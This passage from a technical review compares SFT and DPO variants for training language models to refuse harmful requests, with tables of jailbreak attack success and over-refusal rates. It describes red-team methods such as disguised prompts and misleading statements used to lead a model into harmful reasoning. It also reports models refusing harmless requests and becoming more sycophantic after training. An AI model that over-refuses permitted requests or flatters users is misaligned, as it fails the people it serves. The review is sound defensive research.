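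|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 74.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 89.2% | 73.0% |

Stale SFT lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas accuracy after fresh SFT was 89.1%. This is good evidence that training on old responses can harm a much stronger model.

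DPO did best on the smallest model and worst on Gemini, which became more sycophantic than before training. Stale SFT still scored lower than DPO on Gemini when the researchers combined sycophancy with accuracy. Irpan and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may have happened because many of Gemini's pairs contained two similar correct answers. The researchers kept only the jailbreak prompts on which the wrapper had changed a refusal into an answer, but they describe no such filter for sycophancy. Gemini already resisted the user's suggestion most of the time, so its chosen and rejected responses would often have agreed. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses are the most prone to likelihood displacement. Gemma 2 2B gave in about half the time, so more of its pairs would have contrasted a right answer with a wrong one.

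### Three failed attempts with Manacá-1B

Manacá-1B is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, built at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three attempts to make it refuse harmful requests with DPO. None of them worked:

| Attempt | Model | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First generation | Off-policy pairs from the harmful part of a Portuguese dataset |
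| 2 | First generation | Refusals chosen over the model's own harmful responses |
| 3 | Second generation | About 28,400 pairs from one public dataset, plus pairs from another |

The second attempt is the most informative because the training figures looked excellent but the model's behaviour did not change. By the end of training, the model favoured the refusal in nearly every pair, and the scaled margin $\beta\Delta$ had reached 1.03. Menezes and colleagues call this margin perfect, although a DPO margin has no maximum. When the model wrote its own responses to 16 held-out harmful requests, it refused none of them, and its behaviour on the training prompts had not changed either.

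The chosen responses gained probability, so likelihood displacement doesn't explain this failure. The logged rewards, with $\beta = 0.1$, imply that the log probability of a typical refusal rose by 8.5 and that of a typical harmful response fell by 1.8. The refusal became almost 5,000 times as likely ($e^{8.5}$), but it may have started out so unlikely that the model would still almost never write it. The harmful response kept about a sixth of its former probability. Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the first token of the reply, which a large margin doesn't necessarily change.

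Another explanation is that the training changed the model too little. The run had 153 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and updated only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model. Two studies described below also trained adapters with DPO, at learning rates 50 and 200 times higher, and both changed their models' behavior. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but the same pairs might have worked with other settings.

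Safety SFT worked much better. The second-generation model had refused about 1% to 3% of 218 held-out harmful requests. After training on 1,539 refusals mixed with ordinary and helpful examples, it refused 97.2%. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. A program counted the refusals by their wording. The researchers read the six responses to harmful requests that it had not recognised as refusals and found only one that was harmful.

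Even so, this isn't a controlled comparison of SFT with DPO. The first two DPO attempts used an earlier model, none of the attempts used the refusals from the successful SFT run, and the team revised its SFT data over three rounds. A fair test would have started from the same model and used those 1,539 refusals as the chosen responses in DPO. Manacá does show that SFT can teach refusals to a model that almost never refuses, and that developers still need to read the model's responses when DPO training metrics look good.

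### How SafeDPO reorders pairs

Standard DPO follows whatever preferences the dataset contains, and people sometimes prefer a harmful response because it is more helpful. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the stricter goal of giving unsafe responses no probability, and shows that any safe response must then rank above any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. SafeDPO therefore swaps the two responses in a pair when only the chosen one is unsafe, and discards the pair when both are unsafe.

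For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, SafeDPO also subtracts a margin $m$ inside the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - m)$. The training step is then weighted by $\sigma(m - \beta\Delta)$. With $m = 10$, this weight stays close to 1 until $\beta\Delta$ approaches 10, whereas DPO's weight starts at 0.5 and soon shrinks. Kim and colleagues proved that the margin doesn't change the ideal solution, but real training stops short of that solution. In their experiments, a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

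They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that records which response is more helpful, which is safer and whether each is safe. They then tested it on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts as well as the 250 harmless ones.

| Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful response chosen | 14.5% | 0% |
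| Same, without pairs whose chosen response was unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, safer response chosen | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing the pairs with an unsafe chosen response helped only a little. SafeDPO did far better by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs when the rejected one was safe. The margin also helped, but in other tests SafeDPO produced mostly safe responses without it, and adding a margin to ordinary DPO did not make the model as safe. In the swapped pairs, the harmful response had been the more helpful one, just as a finished phishing email would please the user more than a refusal. Such harmful responses seem worth keeping as rejected responses.

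Kim and colleagues also had five people rate responses to 100 questions from the dataset. The raters judged 43% of the starting SFT model's responses safe, compared with 94.3% after SafeDPO, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.868 to 0.499. GPT-4, by contrast, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods. The researchers suspect that automatic judges' helpfulness ratings partly reflect safety, so studies that rely on such judges may underestimate how much safety training reduces helpfulness.

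### IPO and Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared DPO, SafeDPO and two other preference methods on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first gave every model ordinary instruction training with SFT, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF separately with each method from that starting point. Because the SFT stage included no specific safety training, the experiment can't show how SFT on the safe responses would have compared with the preference methods.

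IPO, short for identity preference optimization, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\kappa}\right)^2$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number set by the developer. The loss is lowest when the gap $\Delta$ reaches a fixed target, and it rises again if the gap becomes wider. MTSA's loss has the same shape, but its target depends on how the two conversations ended.

Suan, their own method, combines a preference term with a penalty for change. Let $d$ be the chosen response's log probability minus the rejected one's, both under the model in training. Let $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$ be the amounts by which the two log probabilities have moved away from the reference model's. The loss is

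$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma(d + \tau) + \beta\left[\log\cosh\frac{\delta^+}{2} + \log\cosh\frac{\delta^-}{2}\right]$$

where $\tau$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers set by the developer.

The preference term compares the responses' current probabilities and leaves out the reference model. This avoids a weakness of DPO, which can stop training on a pair while the failed response is still far more probable than the chosen one. In Suan, the weight on such a pair stays close to 1. It falls as the chosen response's probability approaches and then exceeds the failed response's, and a positive $\tau$ makes it fall sooner.

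The regularisation penalty applies to each response separately. Its $\log\cosh$ function is zero at the response's original probability and grows as the probability moves in either direction. If both responses lose probability by the same factor, the DPO loss stays the same but Suan's rises. At the published settings, $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty's pull on a response never exceeds 0.05, while the preference weight can be almost 1. For a single pair, the penalty can therefore outweigh the preference term only after the chosen response has become about seven times as probable as the rejected one. In a training run on Gemma-2, the chosen responses lost much of their probability under DPO and SafeDPO, but Suan largely prevented this loss.

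The table shows results averaged across all eight models. HarmBench here consists of harmful requests without jailbreaks, and OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that look harmful. A language model scored the quality of answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 5.

| Method | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench refused | MT-Bench quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.11 |
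| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.79 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.09 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 2.95 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.24 |

DPO greatly reduced harmful responses without any safety SFT beforehand, so the failure with Manacá was not inevitable. However, the models then refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. IPO kept refusals low but gave much weaker protection. Suan refused as few harmless prompts as IPO and was much safer, though harmful requests still succeeded more than twice as often as after DPO.

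SafeDPO's average quality score combines very different results, 4.15 on Falcon-3 and only 1.71 on Gemma-2. The low attack success rate on Gemma-2 means little because a model that writes nonsense rarely gives harmful help. Kim and colleagues saw no such collapse in models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan but used published default settings for the other methods, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. They also chose $\tau$ partly by its results on XSTest and two other tests that they later used for the comparison. HarmBench, OR-Bench and MT-Bench were not among those three. They did not test jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether Suan's balance would be the same in a red-team dialogue.

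### Adding DPO after safety SFT

Developers can combine supervised training with DPO, as Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) did with Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*. In the supervised stage, the model learned to reason about safety policies before answering. The data contained 5,000 harmful or sensitive prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones, with about a tenth held back for evaluation. This stage raised the share of safe responses to jailbreaks from 51.1% to 94.0%. Training on the original safe responses, without the reasoning, raised it only to 67.0%.

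For DPO, the researchers took 3,000 new prompts and sampled responses from the trained model. Even the worst samples followed the safety policies nearly as well as the best, so they made poor rejected responses. The researchers then had another model write misleading statements and put these before the prompt to lead the trained model into harmful reasoning. They used the resulting responses as the rejected ones. This gave DPO the failures it needs, which are scarce after any successful safety SFT because the model resists most attacks.

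DPO made the model safer on ordinary harmful prompts and on jailbreaks. However, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that it answered fell from 91.84% to 80.67%, so refusals more than doubled. Since 94% of the model's responses to jailbreaks were already safe before DPO, DPO could have improved that figure by at most 6 points. For many applications, such a small gain would not justify the extra refusals.

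In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) also started with safety SFT. They trained four base models on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones, either with plain responses or with reasoning before each response. They then applied standard DPO to the models trained on plain responses, and their own method, AW-DPO, to those trained with reasoning. The table gives the average attack success rate on SORRY-Bench requests in their original form and in 20 disguised forms, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages.

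| Base model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT, then DPO | Reasoning SFT | Reasoning SFT, then AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

Adding DPO reduced attack success on every model. Better SFT targets also helped considerably. On Llama-2-7B, SFT with reasoning but no DPO did slightly better than plain safety SFT followed by DPO.

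AW-DPO addresses cases in which the reasoning is safe but the final answer is not, or the reverse. These made up about 15% of the failures after reasoning SFT. A judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately, and the part whose score differs more between the chosen and rejected responses gets more weight in the loss. If the harm scores differ by 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.7 for the answer, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875. The last column of the table doesn't isolate the effect of this weighting, because AW-DPO also had different training pairs and a different starting model from standard DPO. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B with the same data, AW-DPO was safer than standard DPO and more accurate on MMLU.

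Hu and colleagues measured usefulness by MMLU accuracy, which doesn't detect over-refusal. Their main example of DPO reducing usefulness, a fall in Mistral's accuracy from 48.32% to 41.45%, is also doubtful because Mistral's average and standard deviation after DPO are identical to those for Llama-2-7B. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. On the other two models, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.5 points.

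The test of AW-DPO at different learning rates is relevant to Manacá's failure. Before AW-DPO, attacks on the Llama-3.2-3B model succeeded 7.60% of the time. Training at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ barely changed this, to 7.57%, while training at $10^{-6}$ reduced it to 0.58%. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$, attacks succeeded 6.93% of the time and MMLU accuracy fell to 26%, close to chance. The same data and loss can therefore give very different results depending on the learning rate, so a study that reports only one learning rate gives little evidence against DPO.

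### Choosing a method

The studies support different conclusions because they held different things constant:

| Study | Comparison | Held fixed | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | Fresh SFT and DPO | Starting model, prompts, safe responses | Learning rate, tuned for each method |
| Menezes and colleagues | DPO and safety SFT | Model architecture | Training data, model generation, amount of tuning |
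| Kim and colleagues | DPO variants and SafeDPO | Starting model, source dataset | Pair selection and order, safety margin |
| Cherednichenko and Klypa | Four preference methods | Starting models, source dataset | Only Suan had tuned settings |
| Kumarage and colleagues | Before and after DPO | Model, tests | 3,000 extra prompts for DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | Before and after DPO or AW-DPO | Base models, tests | Extra training data, reasoning in some versions |

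SFT is the better starting point for a model that rarely refuses, because it directly raises the probability of a refusal. Manacá is the clearest example, although its comparison was unequal. SFT also seems preferable when unnecessary refusals would be a serious problem and the model can generate its own fresh corrections. In the DeepMind experiment, SFT gave most of DPO's protection with fewer refusals on WildJailbreak, and it protected against sycophancy more reliably on every model except the smallest.

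The case for DPO without safety SFT is strongest when the model already refuses plain requests and fails mainly on disguised ones. This was true in the DeepMind experiment, where DPO protected the larger Gemma models better than SFT did. The preference pairs should contrast clearly safe responses with clearly harmful ones, and the developer needs to test the model on harmless requests as well as attacks.

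SFT followed by DPO has the best evidence for minimizing successful attacks. Hu and colleagues and Kobza and colleagues both saw large further reductions when they added DPO after SFT. The main risk is over-refusal, though Kobza and colleagues' second version of DPO largely removed it. Neither group tried the extra DPO data in SFT, so the data itself may account for some of the improvement.

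## Experiments on who writes the safe response

Kobza and colleagues got their corrections from Claude, while Irpan and colleagues used refusals from the model being trained. In the broadest comparison of sources, corrections from a stronger model gave some of the worst results, even though they should be better written and more reliably safe.

### Seven sources of pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model first had SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. The researchers then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping the prompts the same and taking the responses from seven sources:

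- **Own responses, ranked:** the model wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
- **GPT-4o and own:** GPT-4o's response was always the chosen one and the model's own always the rejected one.
- **Larger model and own:** the same, with larger open models in place of GPT-4o.
- **Human-chosen and own:** the chosen response was the one that people had preferred in the original dataset.
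- **Six-model pool:** the reward model picked the best and worst from the responses of all six models.
- **Eleven-model pool:** the same, with GPT-4o and four larger models added.
- **Original pairs:** both responses and the human label came from the dataset.

For the test, the trained models answered the first 100 requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

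| Pairs | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, ranked | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14.3% |
| Eleven-model pool | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Original pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Six-model pool | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o and own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 53.8% |
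| Larger model and own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 54.8% |
| Human-chosen and own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 56.5% |

Training on the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate on all six models. When the model's own response was the rejected one, chosen responses picked by people did as badly as those from stronger models, though Wang and colleagues single out stronger models as the worst source. Other language models wrote the responses that people picked from, so the experiment doesn't test corrections written by people.

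The original pairs have the same chosen responses as the human-chosen and own pairs. Replacing only the rejected response with the model's own more than doubled the average attack success rate, from 25.7% to 56.5%. Who wrote the safe response therefore can't fully explain the differences in attack success rate.

The labels may be part of the explanation. In the three worst sources, the model's own response was always the rejected one, whether or not it was harmful. After so much safety SFT, the models probably refused many of the prompts, and DPO would then have trained them away from their own refusals. In the other four sources, a reward model or a person compared the two responses. The averages for the three sources that used the reward model range only from 14.3% to 28.3%. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model pairs in which the reward model picks both the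 chosen and the rejected response. Results for these versions would have helped to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of who wrote the response, but the full table of safety results does not include them.

### Learning the style instead of the rule

Wang and colleagues have a different explanation. Suppose GPT-4o writes $c_4$ for the phishing dialogue and the corrections for thousands of other failures. The chosen responses are then all in GPT-4o's style, and the rejected ones are in the smaller model's. DPO can reduce its loss by making GPT-4o's style more probable and the smaller model's less probable, without teaching the model which requests to refuse. Because DPO gives a pair less weight as the pair's margin grows, training could almost stop before the model has learned much about safety.

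To test how easily chosen and rejected responses could be told apart, the researchers trained a linear classifier to label them. On pairs that combined a GPT-4o response with one of the model's own, it scored nearly all the chosen responses close to 1 and the rejected ones close to 0. On pairs made by ranking the model's own responses, the scores overlapped. The DPO loss also fell almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the others.

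A high score from the classifier doesn't prove that style is the problem, since refusals and harmful answers also use different words. Across all models and sources, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately easy to separate. When pairs were very hard to separate, the two responses may have differed too little in safety to teach the model anything. Razin and colleagues likewise found that training on pairs of similar responses can harm a model. The best pairs would then differ clearly in safety and as little as possible in everything else.

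The researchers tried to find the feature responsible by changing the human-chosen and own pairs in three ways. The attack success rate started at 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when both responses in each pair were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes solved the problem. Style remains a plausible cause, but nobody has shown which part of it matters.

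### How far the ranking holds

With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is a single response. The gap between 14.3% and 53.8% is too large and too consistent to be chance, but Qwen2's results for the two best sources, 27% and 30%, are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern after training on 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Counting only the worst score ignores partly harmful answers. Average scores on the full scale still favour the model's own responses on every model, although the lead over the eleven-model pool is narrow on Mistral 0.3 (1.30 to 1.32). An older measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase, favours the eleven-model pool. The average success rate is 36% for the pool and 54% for the model's own responses. Unusually worded refusals could account for some of this difference.

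A response can get GPT-4o's top score of 5 without being much use to an attacker. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, one model got a 5 for a paragraph that described what the script should do but contained no code.

The study has no results from before DPO, so the GPT-4o pairs may have made the models less safe or just improved them less than the other pairs did. It also doesn't test for over-refusal. The AdvBench requests are plain, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks or long conversations.

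### Human-written refusals and perplexity

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making DPO safety pairs for Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video company Bilibili. In both, the rejected response came from the model after SFT. The chosen response was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one that the same model generated with a system prompt instructing it to refuse. The developers adopted the model's own refusals because the human-written ones had high perplexity, made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had learned earlier.

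Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a response of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of 0.05. The less probable the text, the more training has to change the model to make it likely, and those changes can affect unrelated answers.

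Human-written refusals create a further problem with DPO, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. They make it easier for the model to satisfy DPO by learning a stock sentence, because they start out less probable under the model. A 20-token refusal with a perplexity of 20 has a log probability of about −60, which can rise by up to 60. With $\beta = 0.1$, that rise alone could bring the scaled margin to 6 and the loss almost to zero. The log probability of a refusal of the same length with a perplexity of 2 can rise by only about 14, which leaves the loss at 0.22 or more unless the failed response also becomes less probable.

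The wording of the refusal may matter too. In the report's example, a user asks how to make a computer virus. In the human-written refusal, the assistant says it can't answer "for now" and invites another question, a reply that could follow any request. The model's own refusal is more closely tied to the request because it mentions computer viruses.

This is weak evidence, because Li and colleagues give no refusal rates, perplexities or forgetting scores for the two versions. It is still useful as a development team's account of trying both. Less generic human refusals might have done better.

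### Own answers to harmless requests

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Safety for Whom?*, but of answers to harmless prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B with SFT to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Qwen generated the refusals. To limit over-refusal, they added about 5,000 harmless prompts, with answers taken from an outside dataset in one set and generated by Qwen in the other. The two sets shared 4,953 prompts, and a classifier had checked that Qwen's answers were not refusals.

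After four passes through the data, the model trained on outside answers refused 38 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts (15.20%), while the model trained on its own answers refused 13 (5.20%). The drop was larger in a second pair of runs, which used a different set of refusals: from 25.20% to 4.40%. However, training a model on its own answers made harmful responses to other safety tests slightly more common.

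Changing the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a training run, moved XSTest refusals by up to 8 points in some of the researchers' other runs, so the 10-point drop would be uncertain without the second comparison. The outside answers had also not gone through the classifier, so either the source or the checking could explain the difference. The source is likelier, because checking made no significant difference when the researchers compared checked and unchecked answers by Qwen to another set of harmless prompts.

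At each position in these answers, the loss penalised the model for moving away from the next-token probabilities it had before safety training. The model wasn't trained to imitate the answers; their text only determined where this penalty applied. Qwen's own answers cover the kind of text it produces in use, while much of the outside text is probably text it would never write. That could explain the result, but it also means the experiment doesn't show whose refusals a model should imitate.

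### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, a model can correct itself without writing a complete safe response. The student is the model in training, and the teacher is the same model with extra instructions to refuse harmful requests. The student starts answering a harmful request, and at each position the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token. With $\pi_T(v)$ as the teacher's probability for token $v$, the difference at one position is

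$$D = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

Training reduces this difference. If the student would continue with "The" and the teacher gives "But" a higher probability, the student learns to turn towards a refusal at that point. The text is on-policy because the student generated it.

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this method. One is that the more unsafe text the student has already written, the less often the teacher can bring the answer back to safety. They therefore limit the student's answers to 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, using the longest limit at which the teacher still succeeds at least 75% of the time. The limit rises as the student improves.

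The other weakness is that much of the difference between teacher and student is stylistic. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total difference, and 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. EOPSA trains only on the roughly 2% of tokens that show a turn towards refusal, a check for risk or a mention of harm. Without this filter, Qwen3-1.7B's average safety score fell from 91.2% to 86.1%, and its reasoning score also fell. This is better evidence than the classifier in *More is Less* that irrelevant differences interfere with safety training, because the filter removes them directly. The experiment also shows that a refusal prompt changes a model's style, so even the refusals a model writes itself don't fully match its usual writing.

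Liu and colleagues compared EOPSA with several other methods, two of which used SFT. STAR-1 takes its safe responses from a stronger model, and ThinkSafe has the model being trained write its own, using a prompt that tells it to refuse. The columns below show averages over four safety tests, two sets of harmless requests and four reasoning tests.

| Model | Training | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
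|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8 |
| | STAR-1 | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3 |
| | ThinkSafe | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3 |
| | EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 71.4% | 1.2% | 74.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 92.8% | 13.2% | 72.6 |
| | ThinkSafe | 93.0% | 2.8% | 74.1 |
| | EOPSA | 98.1% | 6.2% | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 45.2% | 1.4% | 66.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 92.0% | 29.2% | 66.3 |
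| | ThinkSafe | 70.4% | 4.2% | 64.8 |
| | EOPSA | 96.1% | 14.6% | 66.7 |

Training on the stronger model's responses caused far more over-refusal than training on the model's own, but it protected two of the three models much better. Irpan and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off on Gemma 3 with responses from an older model. STAR-1 and ThinkSafe also differ in their prompts and amount of data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from who wrote the responses. EOPSA was the safest of the three methods on every model, but on the DeepSeek model it still refused about one in seven harmless requests.

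### Why the results conflict

Zhang and colleagues made Zephyr safer with corrections from GPT-3.5. This doesn't necessarily contradict *More is Less*, because outside corrections could improve a model and still work less well than its own responses. Zhang and colleagues only compared Zephyr before and after training, and didn't test training it on its own refusals. Wang and colleagues compared sources of responses with each other without reporting results from before training.

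The data also differed in ways that favoured Zephyr. The rejected responses in the new pairs were all known failures, so none should have been a good refusal. Most of the preference data came from many other models, so GPT-3.5's style was a much less reliable sign of a chosen response than GPT-4o's style was in pairs where GPT-4o wrote every chosen response.

The stage of training may also matter. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO with on-policy pairs (the model's own responses) and off-policy pairs (responses from elsewhere), all labelled by the same preference model. They measured general helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. In the first round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with on-policy pairs and to 27.7% with off-policy pairs. A version of Zephyr that had only been through SFT improved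 more with off-policy pairs, rising from 8.1% to 20.8%, compared with 13.7% for on-policy pairs. A second round with on-policy pairs after the off-policy round raised Zephyr's score to 33.3%, the best result for that model. Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse with on-policy pairs in the first round.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model at an early stage needs varied examples of what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality responses close to its own. This could help explain Zhang and colleagues' success with GPT-3.5, because they also started from a Zephyr model that had only been through SFT. The link is tentative because helpfulness and safety may not follow the same pattern.

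Outside responses can also be worse simply because a weaker model wrote them. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model's responses, and did better when trained on its own. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality, but this is hard to establish because the outside model was much smaller.

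Manacá had the opposite problem, because training on pairs with its own responses failed to make it refuse. Menezes and colleagues attribute this to its strong tendency to comply and the small dataset. Model size alone doesn't explain this well, because Index-1.9B is only slightly larger and its developers preferred the refusals it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues' models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples, and the Index model could at least refuse when told to. Manacá had no comparable safety training before its DPO attempts.

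The tests also differed, because Manacá had to refuse, whereas a model in *More is Less* could avoid a top harm score with a vague or useless answer. If judged by refusal phrases, the models trained on their own responses would have failed more than half the time. They still did far better than Manacá, but the contrast is smaller than the main results suggest.

### When the model cannot yet refuse

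Before using a model's own responses, a developer should check how often it can produce a safe one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical filter. The developers sampled four responses to each safety prompt and had a larger model score them from 1 to 5. They kept a pair only if the best response scored above 3 and the worst scored at least one point lower.

If a model gives a safe response with probability $p$, the chance that all four samples are unsafe is $(1-p)^4$. This is about 6% at $p = 0.5$ but 89% at $p = 0.03$, where the filter would discard most of the prompts on which the model needs training. The filter can also let through a pair with scores of 5 and 4, in which both responses are safe, so a developer might want to require that the rejected response be harmful.

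López-Ávila and colleagues measured this loss. With one attempt per prompt, Qwen3-8B failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 harmful prompts (19.88%), despite instructions to refuse. They then built a version that retried failed prompts, first with the same instructions and then with stronger ones, which left 79 failures (0.20%). Retrying takes little compute, and each refusal still responds to its own prompt.

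For prompts that still fail, they borrow a refusal that the model wrote for another request and that doesn't mention the topic. Such a general refusal can fit harmless requests as easily as the human-written one in the Index report. In the runs where answers to harmless prompts came from an outside source, over-refusal was 25.20% with borrowed refusals and 15.20% without them. However, the dataset with borrowed refusals also contained about 8,000 more refusals, which could also have raised over-refusal. The difference disappeared when Qwen wrote the answers to the harmless prompts.

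Leaving out the earlier turns may help when generating a correction for a long dialogue. By the fourth turn of the phishing dialogue, the model has already written part of the email, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a refusal prompt may no longer be enough. Using a refusal of the clean prompt, as Irpan and colleagues did, avoids this problem, though the refusal may need a small edit to make sense after the email's opening paragraph.

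If the model almost never refuses under any instructions, it is better to start with refusals from another source. Manacá learned to refuse through SFT on a fixed set of refusals that apparently did not come from the model itself. After such training, the developer can collect the model's own refusals and failures for DPO. This order also worked best for Zephyr in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

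Some corrections require knowledge that a refusal prompt can't supply, such as how to close a security hole in a program. A stronger model or a person has to provide these corrections. Making a small edit to the original model's program would keep the two responses in the pair closer in style than rewriting it completely.

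## Experiments on the mix of refusals and ordinary answers

In a dataset built only from red-team dialogues, nearly every conversation about passwords or fake bank emails ends in a refusal. A model can fit this data equally well by refusing only people who want to steal a password or by refusing anyone who mentions one. DPO and responses from outside sources can also add to over-refusal, but this problem comes from the choice of prompts, so it can arise with any training method and whoever writes the responses.

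### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from about 250 attack prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They then trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 on the original attacks, paired with refusals. The model refused 3.63% of the harmless versions before training and all of them afterwards. When they mixed in ordinary instructions, with 80% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71.37%. The model refused looser paraphrases less often (45.38%), so refusals of harmless requests depended on how closely the requests resembled an attack.

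In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to explain the spread. A training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to another, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are. Harmful prompts have gradients very similar to those of harmless look-alikes such as "How to kill a python process", and ordinary SFT barely changed this similarity.

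Three models trained on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, refused between 21% and 34% of the harmless XSTest prompts, although refusals made up less than 5% of their training data. Even adding those same test prompts to the training data lowered the range only to between 16% and 26%. It worked better to add a stage before SFT that separated the model's internal representations of harmful prompts from those of harmless prompts that resemble them. With this stage, Llama-3-8B answered 85% of harmless OR-Bench prompts instead of 59%, while its safety score fell only from 93% to 91%.

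### Manacá's three training rounds

The Manacá team ran into over-refusal when it enlarged its safety data. Its SFT mixture contained refusals of harmful requests, helpful answers to harmless ones, and general instruction data.

| Round | Refusals | Helpful examples | General examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 100% | 50.0% |
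| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

For the first round, the team raised the number of harmful requests used to produce the refusals from 50 to 465 but kept the general data at 200 examples. General data fell from about half of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the share of general data in the second round cut over-refusal by more than half. The model still refused some requests that it should have answered, such as how to help a friend in crisis, so for the third round the team repeated good answers to such requests in the training data.

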